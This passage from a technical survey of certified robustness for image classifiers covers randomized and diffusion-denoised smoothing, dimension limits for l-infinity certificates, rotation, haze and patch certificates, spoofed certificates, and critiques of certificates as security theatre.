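where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises. (This $\alpha_t$ is unrelated to the error probability $\alpha$.) Dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives the original image plus noise of variance $(1 - \alpha_t)/\alpha_t$. To use the model for smoothing, one finds the step at which

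$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1 - \alpha_t}{\alpha_t},$$

multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and runs the denoiser. The model measures brightness from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles the size of the noise. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ on the usual scale therefore corresponds to the step where $\alpha_t$ is 0.5.

Image generators normally remove noise over hundreds of steps, but Carlini and colleagues used a single step. This was much faster and more accurate, perhaps because every further step adds new noise and loses information about the original image. Using a publicly available diffusion model and classifier without retraining either, they reached 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with the previous best of 57%. On ordinary images, the classifier alone was 88.6% accurate and the smoothed version 82.8%.

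Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, traced some of the remaining errors to the denoiser. The image it returns differs from the original by $\sigma$ times the error in its noise estimate, so at high noise levels the classifier receives images unlike those in its training data. The researchers applied adversarial training to the noise: they searched for noise that made the classifier do worst after denoising, then trained the classifier on the resulting images.

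Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, removed the separate denoiser. They first trained a network to produce similar internal features for copies of the same image with slightly different amounts of noise, then trained it to classify noisy images directly. Each noisy copy therefore needs only one pass through one network.

### ImageNet results and their cost

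The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at three $\ell_2$ radii. Lei and colleagues measured the times on a single A800 graphics processor, and the time for diffusion denoising is for a version with a smaller classifier.

| Method | Test images | Noisy copies | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 1 min 20 s |
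| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 3 min 52 s |
| Lei and colleagues, smaller network | 500 | 10,000 | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% | 6 s |
| Lei and colleagues, larger network | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 1 min 41 s |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% | not given |

The highest figures come from only 100 test images. At radius 0.5, sampling error could move the 74% by almost nine points in either direction, so it isn't clearly better than the 71.1% from 2022. On the same 100 images, a classifier trained on ordinary noisy and denoised images reached 68%, 59% and 39% at the three radii, so the new training certified six, five and one more images. The clearest progress since 2022 is in speed. In tests by Lei and colleagues, their smaller network was nearly 40 times faster than the version of diffusion denoising they timed and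 had higher certified accuracy at all three radii.

Smoothing also certifies far more images than deterministic methods. At radius 1, Lei and colleagues report 51.2% certified accuracy with smoothing, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt network, which is deterministic. But LipNeXt needs only one pass per image and has no sampling error.

*RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with 100,000 noisy copies of each, takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. The copies are independent, so an operator can spread them over many processors, but the total work stays the same. If certifying a picture takes one processor 6 seconds, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would need 180 processors to certify them all.

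Several methods from 2026 reduce the computation required. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculations on a linear approximation of the network, and reports that certification is nearly ten times faster. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote's outcome, then calibrates its predictions on a set of examples.

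Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certification vote with a test on one noisy copy, such as whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using unlabelled images from the expected deployment. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of predictions with 2,000 network runs per image. With the one-copy test, 56.11% passed using 51 runs per image, 50 of which were for choosing the label.

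The saving comes from a weaker guarantee. On average, at most 5% of future inputs that resemble the calibration images will pass the test even though an attacker has changed their predicted class. This limit doesn't apply to any particular image or class, so the false approvals could all fall on one kind of image, which an attacker could target. An ordinary smoothing certificate makes no assumption about which images arrive, so this method gives up part of the independence from deployment context that makes certificates useful.

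### The dimension barrier

Gaussian noise suits the $\ell_2$ norm. In 2020, several groups proved that smoothing works much worse for $\ell_p$ norms with $p > 2$, including $\ell_\infty$, when images have many pixels.

A classifier that only adds up the numbers in an image shows why. Suppose it returns class A while the sum of the changes to an image's $d$ numbers stays below a threshold, and class B otherwise. Independent noise mostly cancels in the sum, whose standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. If A has probability 0.99 under noise, the threshold is therefore $2.33\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who raises every number by $\epsilon$ shifts the sum by $d\epsilon$, because these changes all point the same way. The smoothed classifier's answer changes once

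$$\epsilon > \frac{2.33\,\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

A certificate based only on the vote must also hold for this classifier, so it can't cover a larger $\ell_\infty$ radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the limit is about 5.4 brightness steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.76 on ImageNet, which is less than the smallest change an image file can store. Certifying 8 steps on ImageNet with the same share of votes would require a $\sigma$ of about 5.2, more than five times the full range from black to white, and noise that strong would hide almost all of the picture.

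Other noise distributions don't avoid the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels. If the two leading classes have probabilities $p_1 \ge 1/2$ and $p_2$, the largest certifiable $\ell_p$ radius is at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{8}}\, d^{\,1/p - 1/2} \left( (1 - p_1)^{-1/2} + p_2^{-1/2} \right).$$

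For $\ell_\infty$, the factor containing $d$ is $1/\sqrt{d}$, as in the example. Gaussian smoothing already gives an $\ell_\infty$ radius that shrinks at this rate, so changing the shape of the noise can't improve the dependence on $d$.

Uniform noise is worse. Kumar and colleagues proved that if every number receives uniform noise between $-b$ and $b$, the certified $\ell_\infty$ radius is below $2b/d$, however one-sided the vote is. Such noise fills a cube around the image, and in high dimensions, moving the cube slightly along every axis leaves almost no overlap with its original position. An ImageNet image has 150,528 numbers, so moving the cube by a thousandth of its width along each axis leaves an overlap of about $10^{-65}$ of its volume. The base classifier's answers in the original cube are therefore almost no evidence of its answers in the new one.

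In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that pixels receive independent noise. They showed that any noise that guarantees an $\ell_p$ radius of $\epsilon$ for every base classifier must have variance that grows at least as fast as $d^{1 - 2/p}\epsilon^2$ on 99% of the pixels. For $\ell_\infty$, its standard deviation must therefore grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}$. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) report in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that Yang and colleagues proved a similar conflict between radius and accuracy for large $p$.

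The exponent $1/p - 1/2$ is zero for $p = 2$, so this barrier doesn't shrink $\ell_2$ radii. Larger images can even help. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels reduces independent noise to a quarter of its size, so a high-resolution photograph can stay recognisable under noise that would hide a low-resolution one. Cohen and colleagues argue that designers can therefore use more noise at higher resolutions and certify larger $\ell_2$ radii.

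The barrier limits what the vote alone can prove. Smoothed classifiers may still be robust to $\ell_\infty$ changes, since a real network may be nothing like the one that adds up pixels. To prove more, Mohapatra and colleagues also estimate the gradient of the vote, which measures how quickly the leading class's probability changes around the image. If the gradient is smaller than a flat boundary would produce, the worst case in the original proof is impossible. If it is as large as possible, the boundary must be flat and its direction is known, so changes in many other directions are safe.

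They proved that the gradient and all higher derivatives together would determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier completely. In principle, a certificate could then cover every change that leaves the leading class with more than half of the votes, for any norm. In practice they used only the gradient, because estimating derivatives from votes takes many samples. Using the gradient substantially increased $\ell_1$ radii, which measure a change by the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, and $\ell_2$ radii for changes to a single colour channel. General $\ell_2$ radii grew only slightly. For $\ell_\infty$, the method improved the usual Gaussian bounds on CIFAR-10, whose images have about one fiftieth as many numbers as ImageNet photographs.

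Another approach reduces the number of dimensions before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects images onto a smaller space that leaves out directions in which the data hardly vary. An attacker can't use those directions because the classifier no longer receives them. In Prach and Lampert's experiments, ordinary networks could classify CIFAR-10 images from the faint patterns in such directions alone, which suggests why removing them could help. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also adds noise in a lower-dimensional space, and proves an $\ell_2$ radius for the original image. Unlike the gradient method, both approaches change the classifier itself, so ordinary predictions also lose any useful detail that the smaller space leaves out.

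## When real changes fall outside the perturbation set

Most of the certificates described so far cover a ball in the $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm, because such sets are easy to handle mathematically. Cameras, weather and attackers often change images in other ways, so a valid certificate can leave out the changes that worry an operator. It can also cover too much, if the true class of some inputs in the set is different.

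### Converting between norms

Suppose a network has an $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $r$ for an input made up of $d$ numbers. The certificate also covers some $\ell_\infty$ changes, because for any change $\delta$

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

An $\ell_2$ guarantee of radius $r$ implies an $\ell_\infty$ guarantee of radius $r/\sqrt{d}$, because the squared $\ell_2$ norm is a sum of $d$ squares, none larger than the largest one. It doesn't imply a larger $\ell_\infty$ radius, because changing every number by $r/\sqrt{d}$ already gives an $\ell_2$ norm of $r$.

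For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. An $\ell_2$ radius of 1 therefore guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only 0.0026, about two thirds of a brightness step. Covering eight steps would take an $\ell_2$ radius of 12.2, but smoothing certifies at most 40% of ImageNet photographs even at a radius of 2.

The loss is smaller on CIFAR-10, where $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255 requires an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.43. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) reports that Blum and colleagues reached 62.6% certified accuracy at 2/255 with smoothing. That is close to the 66.04% of the best network trained with interval bounds. At 8/255, *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) lists 25.2% for smoothing, well below SortNet's 40.39%. At 16/255, smoothing certified only 10%, the same as a classifier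 that always gives the same answer.

Converting an $\ell_\infty$ guarantee to an $\ell_2$ guarantee works no better. The largest change to any one input value never exceeds the $\ell_2$ length of the whole change, so an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 guarantees an $\ell_2$ radius of 8/255, or about 0.03.

### Rotation and other movements

Small movements can produce large changes in an image's pixel values. If a 224 by 224 pixel photograph is black on the left half and white on the right, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 672 numbers from one extreme to the other. This change has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 26 and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1, the largest possible, although few people would notice it. Cullen and colleagues therefore warn that ordinary $\ell_p$ certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and translations.

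A better approach is to describe the change by its own parameter, such as the angle of rotation. To find a pixel's value after a rotation by $\theta$, a program rotates the pixel's position back by $\theta$, usually lands between four original pixels and takes a weighted average of them. As the angle varies, each pixel's value follows a curve. DeepG, a method from 2019, encloses this curve between two straight lines. It works on a small interval of angles at a time, and finds the lower line as follows:

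1. Rotate the image by several sample angles and record the pixel's value at each.
2. Fit a line that lies on or below all the samples and as close to them as possible on average. Between samples, the curve may still dip below this line.
3. Calculate a bound $L$ on how much the gap between curve and line can change per degree.
4. Divide the interval into pieces of width $w$. Within a piece, the gap can't be smaller than its value at the midpoint minus $Lw/2$.
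5. Shift the line by the lowest of these bounds, so that it lies below the curve everywhere.

If the gap changes by at most 0.5 per degree and each piece is 0.004 degrees wide, the allowance in step 4 is only 0.001. A verifier such as CROWN then treats the rotation as an extra first layer of the network, with the angle as its only input. This keeps the constraint that all pixels turn together.

DeepG is slow because it solves an optimisation problem for each pixel in step 2 and refines the pieces in step 4 one at a time. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, removed both bottlenecks. They proved that the best line always touches at least one sample, so a short formula can produce every candidate. They also fixed the pieces in advance, which lets a graphics processor handle all pixels at once. Their method, Super-DeepG, gave these results on the first 100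 test images of each dataset:

| Change | Correct when unaltered | Certified | DeepG, time per image | Super-DeepG, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° either way | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.40 s |
| MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel in each direction | 99% | 98% | 461 s | 1.34 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° either way | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.58 s |

Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Accurate bounds matter as much as speed. FGV, a fast method that bounds each step of the rotation separately, certified at most 23% of images on the same CIFAR-10 network, however finely the researchers divided the angles. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations up to 5°, taking 3.7 seconds per image, on a network not trained for rotation.

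Researchers from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their certificates so far cover classification, and detection is the next step. The certificates cover rotations of a stored image, but a camera that tilts in flight also brings new scenery into the frame and may blur the image. The perturbation set includes neither effect.

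### Haze, blur and contrast

Haze is easier to certify than rotation. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model it by mixing each pixel $x_i$ with a haze colour $C$:

$$x_i' = (1 - \epsilon)\,x_i + \epsilon\, C$$

The image goes from clear at $\epsilon = 0$ to a solid block of colour at $\epsilon = 1$. For a given photograph, the formula is linear in $\epsilon$, so a verifier can represent it exactly, without enclosing lines. The verifier Marabou then searches for a haze level between 0 and a chosen limit at which the prediction changes.

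In Paterson and colleagues' comparison of two small networks that read speed-limit signs, the $\ell_\infty$ radius predicted resistance to haze poorly. On one sign, the first network tolerated more haze than the second (up to a level of 0.623, compared with 0.525), even though its prediction could change at a smaller $\ell_\infty$ distance (0.002, compared with 0.006). On another sign, both networks had an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.002, but one tolerated twice as much haze as the other.

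Formal verification also caught an error that testing had missed. The tests used binary search, which assumes that an image stays misclassified once the haze is thick enough to cause an error. For one CIFAR-10 image, this search put the first failure at a haze level of 0.365, but the verifier Marabou found one at 0.072. The search missed it because the network classified the image correctly at some levels between the two. For most images the two methods agreed.

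These proofs cover only small networks, with accuracies of 82% and 85% on the signs and below 50% on CIFAR-10. Paterson and colleagues tested their more accurate networks but did not verify them, and they also tested blur and contrast without verification. The tests still help in choosing a network. The sign network that was most accurate on clear images became less accurate than the next best once haze exceeded about 0.7, and it also did worse under changes in contrast. The haze model is a simplification, since real haze is denser in front of distant objects.

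### Patches and stickers

An attacker with a printed patch can change a few pixels completely but can't slightly adjust every pixel. A patch certificate covers any change inside a small region, usually a square, and no change outside it. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) cites an attack that reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% with a square covering 2% of the image.

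PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, hides parts of the image behind masks. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to German road signs. They used 36 overlapping masks, placed so that at least one covers the entire patch wherever a permitted patch appears. To certify a clean image, the program classifies it under each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 versions in all. If every classification is correct, no permitted patch can change the defended system's output.

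The proof follows from how the system handles an image that may contain a patch. It classifies the image under each of 36 masks. The mask that covers the patch removes the attacker's influence, so its answer is correct. If all 36 answers agree, they are all correct. If they disagree, the system takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every other mask in turn. It returns a minority answer if that answer stays the same under every added mask, and otherwise returns the majority answer. A correct minority answer always passes this test, but a wrong one fails because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer.

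With normally trained networks, the defence certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of road-sign images. A mask over the centre can hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on masked signs, with extra masks near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for the better network, and the defended system's accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

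The certificate covers one square patch that takes up at most 2.4% of the image. *CertMask* (2025) uses similar limits, between 1% and 3% on ImageNet. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), certified accuracy fell almost linearly as the patch grew, even though the true class only had to stay among the top few predictions. Two separate stickers, or one shaped like a pair of glasses, would need a different set of masks. Saxena and colleagues used only digital patches, so they did not test the effects of printing, lighting or viewing angle.

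### Sets that are too large

Enlarging the perturbation set until it includes every change of concern also brings in changes that should alter the label. On MNIST, whose digits are white on black, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.4 allows a black pixel to become a clearly visible grey. An attacker can then draw the missing strokes that turn a 3 into an 8, but a network certified at this radius for the original image must still classify the result as a 3.

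In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then made the test digit more like that image while staying within the radius. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

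At a radius of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the hand edits on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. The team then tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the MNIST test set at radius 0.4:

| Images altered within radius 0.4 | Network agreed with the people |
|---|---|
| 100 altered by the program | 63% |
| 50 altered by hand | 12% |

The proof is correct. The network gave the program's images their original label 96% of the time, as expected from the certificate. But many of those labels were now wrong, so certified accuracy is no longer a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

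Training for robustness seems to make this failure more common. Among images successfully altered at radius 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people's new label on 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none. The comparison involves at most a few dozen images, but networks trained for larger radii also agreed with people less often. Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are neat and centred, and few lie between two classes.

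The radii commonly used for photographs are usually, but not always, too small for such effects. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an $\ell_2$ change of 19, many times the largest radius that current methods certify. They also cite work in which $\ell_\infty$ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson's team found that even at 8/255, some attacked CIFAR-10 images are no longer valid.

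No single radius solves this. Random noise of length 19 hardly affects the goldfinch photograph, so a radius below 19 excludes harmless changes, while a radius above 19 includes the pineapple. A distance that always matched human judgement would avoid this trade-off. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

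### Do attackers make small changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned whether small-norm attacks belong in security research. More than fifty papers on defences assumed that an attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. The team looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling case.

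Some attackers can make changes outside the perturbation set. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or add a border, because viewers don't mind. A spammer can write a new message from scratch, as long as it still advertises the product. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

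An attacker who can choose among ordinary inputs may not need to change any, because the network already misclassifies some. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It works better against many defended networks because they make more errors on unaltered inputs. The attacker would need about two attempts on average against the certifiable CIFAR-10 network that Melis and colleagues trained at 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the strongest MNIST defence of the time, which had resisted all $\ell_\infty$ attacks within its radius. Changing only background pixels reduced its accuracy to zero, and drawing random lines across a digit usually caused an error within about six tries.

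Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument. He argued that an error matters more if attackers can find and repeat it easily, and that designers should weigh accuracy under attack by how often they expect an attack. In one comparison in the paper, a defended network was worth its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of all inputs.

Mangal and colleagues concede that the $\ell_p$ threat model rules out some changes that real attackers can make, and gives attackers more control over the input than many have. They defend robustness under this model as a minimum requirement, since a network that fails under tiny changes can't be safe against an attacker who is free to make larger ones. They also argue that it is the foundation for other kinds of robustness, because researchers can bound a rotation angle the same way they bound a change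 to a pixel. Finally, they point out that nobody can write down a general definition of "looks the same". A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once.

The argument about foundations is right about methods. Super-DeepG passes its lines to CROWN and DeepCert passes its haze formula to Marabou, and researchers had developed both verifiers for simpler sets. It is more doubtful that $\ell_p$ robustness itself carries over to other attacks. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested this with digitally simulated eyeglass frames and stickers. When frames covered 6.5% of a face image, the best adversarially trained network recognised fewer than 40% of faces under strong attacks, and the accuracy of smoothed classifiers often fell almost to zero. On 40 stop signs with stickers,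 the best adversarially trained network stayed below 50% accuracy, and the best smoothed classifier reached just over 60%.

The same networks did much better against the $\ell_p$ attacks they were trained on, so the mismatch between attacks seems to be the main cause. Training on images with adversarial rectangles helped far more, even though neither the frames nor the stickers were simple rectangles. However, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik cite earlier work on malware in which $\ell_p$ training did protect against realistic evasion.

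Even without a general definition of similarity, an operator can choose alternatives to $\ell_p$ balls that are exactly defined and match the deployment, such as ranges of rotation angles, haze levels or patch sizes. Small-norm certificates remain useful where the disturbance is small, as with slight sensor error, or where an attacker has to keep a digital image looking normal. The attacker case may be more common now than in 2018, because people often ask a chatbot about a picture that they can also see. But they rarely have the original for comparison, so the attacker's changes only need to avoid looking suspicious.

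### Protecting only one class

Knowing what an attacker wants can also make a guarantee easier to provide. A spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate mail and gains nothing from the reverse. The same is true of malware and many kinds of fraud. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) therefore certifies only the "sensitive class", the one attackers try to escape.

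Their classifier computes a score $g(x)$ and reports the sensitive class when the score is positive. They restrict the network's weights so that $g$ is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards and never falls below any of its tangent planes. The tangent plane at $x$ therefore limits how quickly the score can fall in any direction, and no change smaller than

$$r = \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_*}$$

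can make it negative. The norm in the denominator depends on the one used for the change. It is $\ell_2$ for $\ell_2$ changes, $\ell_1$ for $\ell_\infty$ changes and $\ell_\infty$ for $\ell_1$ changes. (The full version first passes the input through a simple function, and divides the radius by that function's Lipschitz constant.)

Changing one sign in the two-neuron network from the discussion of verifiers gives a convex example:

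$$g = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) - 0.4$$

At the input $(1, 0.5)$ the score is 1.6 and the gradient is $(2, 0)$, so the certified $\ell_2$ radius is 0.8. The true radius is about 0.85. The tangent plane gives no upper limit on the score, so the method can't certify an input from the other class.

Certification takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a classifier that recognises one family of malware from the bytes of a file, this took 0.003 seconds per file, compared with almost two minutes for smoothing. The certified $\ell_1$ radii were also about a hundred times larger than those from smoothing. Each byte is represented as a number between 0 and 1, so an $\ell_1$ radius of $r$ covers arbitrary changes to up to $r$ bytes.

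Pfrommer and colleagues describe this result as mainly illustrative. A malware author can reorder unrelated instructions, which changes many bytes without changing the program's behaviour. Convexity also limits what the network can learn in practice. A purely convex classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 reached only 73.4% accuracy on its training images, although the team proved that a perfect fit exists.

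The operator can increase the certified radii by lowering the score needed to report the sensitive class, but the filter then blocks more legitimate messages. The approach also assumes that nobody benefits from false alarms. A sender who wanted a spam filter to block a competitor's mail would attack the class that has no certificate.

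## Certified predictions that are wrong, and data that differ from the test set

A certificate guarantees that the model assigns the same class to an input and to others near it. That class may still be wrong, even if the certificate covers every change an attacker can make. Researchers can check correctness when they compute certified accuracy because the test images are labeled. In deployment the true label is unknown, and the inputs may not resemble the test images.

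### Stable but wrong

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that returns the same class for every input, always with 75% of the vote. Randomized smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ would give it a certified radius of about 0.34 on any image. With ten equally common classes, nine out of ten of these certified predictions would be wrong. Certified accuracy would reveal the problem, but a user who receives a single prediction and its radius could not detect it.

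Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. Papers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but this is equivalent only if the input is unaltered and correctly classified. If an attacker has already altered the input, the nearest input with a different predicted class may be one that the network classifies correctly.

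The linear classifier from the start of this report shows how a wrong prediction can be certified. Its margin at the original input was 1.4, and the prediction was safe for $\ell_2$ changes below 0.28. An attacker who moves the input by 0.56 straight towards the boundary changes the margin to −1.4. The prediction is now wrong, but it also has a certified radius of 0.28. Both certificates are valid because the two inputs are 0.56 apart and each certificate covers only changes below 0.28.

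Certifying that a prediction is correct would require knowing the input's true label when the prediction is made, and Brau and colleagues write that no current method comes close to this.

A certificate does restrict an attacker who can change an input by at most $\epsilon$. If the altered input is certified at that radius, the network predicts the same class for the original, so the certified answer can be wrong only if the network misclassifies the original. The LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 misclassifies 7.3% of unaltered test images, so an attacker limited to an $\ell_2$ change of 36/255 can obtain wrong answers certified at that radius on at most 7.3% of the test images. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who can make larger changes.

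### Spoofed certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, produced images that look natural but receive a wrong label with a large certificate. The changes are large in the $\ell_p$ norm but smooth, and they barely affect the colour balance, so they resemble a change in lighting. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labels a black swan as a hook. Against smoothed classifiers, one version of the attack succeeded on every image for which the classifier had not abstained. A stricter version, limited to grey changes, succeeded on 98.5%.

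The table compares the average certified radius of these images with that of unaltered images:

| Dataset | Noise level $\sigma$ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger certified radii on average than the labels of unaltered images. An operator who accepted only predictions with a large radius could therefore reject more genuine images than attacked ones. On ImageNet, such a filter would stop some attacks at the two higher noise levels. But Cullen and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet image, so a wider search might produce larger radii. They also warn that no theory guarantees smaller radii for attacked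 inputs.

Deterministic certificates have the same weakness. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method that combines interval and linear bounds. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the networks certified the correct label on 28% to 29% of unaltered images on average, and a wrong label on about 33% of attacked ones. These wrong-label certificates are still valid, because the network assigns the same wrong label to every image within the certified radius of the attacked image.

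### What an attacker can learn from a certificate

Attackers generally prefer the smallest change that works, because it is the hardest to notice. A certificate rules out successful attacks within a certain radius of an input, so an attacker who knows the radius can avoid searching there. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an attack that uses the radius in this way and compared it with standard attacks on smoothed classifiers.

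On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the new attack found the smallest change of any method on 87% of the images it attacked successfully. Its median change was 0.83 in $\ell_2$ length, compared with 0.92 for projected gradient descent, and the new attack took about a quarter as long. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where the median was 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for projected gradient descent. But the new attack succeeded on only 63% of ImageNet images, compared with 82% for projected gradient descent, so part of the difference may come from the new attack succeeding mainly on easier images.

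The attack doesn't break any certificate. On CIFAR-10, the typical successful change was 56% larger than the certified radius. But knowing the radius lets an attacker find changes outside it with less computation, and those changes are harder to detect, so Cullen and colleagues advise operators to release only the predicted class. Hiding the radius alone isn't enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and $\sigma$ can calculate it.

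Keeping certificates secret helps only against attackers who don't have a copy of the network, since anyone with a copy can compute them. Secrecy is also difficult to combine with abstention. If a system answers only when it can certify an input at radius $\epsilon$, each response reveals whether the input passed. An attacker who can send many queries could use those responses to estimate where the certified region ends.

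### The security-theatre argument

Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", meaning they may make people feel safer without protecting them much. An operator who believes a model is guaranteed to resist adversarial examples may see no need for other protection. An attacker can then use a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover.

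Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that a partial guarantee still improves security by removing a whole class of attacks. But they argue that the way people present certificates may cancel out this benefit, since the word "guarantee" encourages complacency and draws attention away from other defences. Another objection is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who understand their limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that people without this expertise also help make decisions about AI systems, and may overestimate what has been proved.

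The first reply is mathematically correct, as the 7.3% limit for LipNeXt shows. The answer to that reply is a prediction about how people will behave. Cullen and colleagues support this prediction partly by comparison with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for personal data. Companies could advertise that guarantee while disclosing little about the protection it provides.

More precise reporting would remove part of the problem. An operator could describe a certified prediction as "stable within radius $r$" instead of "secure", and publish how often certified predictions are wrong on the test set. If 60% of test images are certified and correct, and 5% are certified and wrong, then one certified prediction in 13 is wrong even without an attacker.

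### How much a score depends on chance

Every certified score describes one trained network on one test set. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much these scores vary between networks that differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, all with almost the same accuracy, about 99.5%. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

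At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of images on average, but the standard deviation across networks was 28.9 percentage points. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, and the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points.

They also tested whether a network that scored high on one set of images would score high on another. For each network, they compared the number of certified images in the first 50 with the number in the other 50. The correlation between the two counts was at least 0.966 on MNIST, but as low as 0.311 on the Mars images.

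The weak correlation may partly reflect the small sample. At that radius, the Mars networks' scores had a standard deviation of only about six images in 100, so a few unusual images in either half could change the networks' ranking. The networks also had ordinary training, and scores may vary less among networks trained for certification. Still, the MNIST result shows that an operator who retrains a network can't assume its certified accuracy will stay the same, even if its ordinary accuracy does.

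### How far certified accuracy can fall

The two halves in that experiment came from the same dataset, but deployed data may come from a different distribution. Let $P$ be the distribution of labelled inputs behind the test set and $Q$ the distribution in deployment. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set $B$ of labelled inputs:

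$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q) = \max_B \, |P(B) - Q(B)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input.

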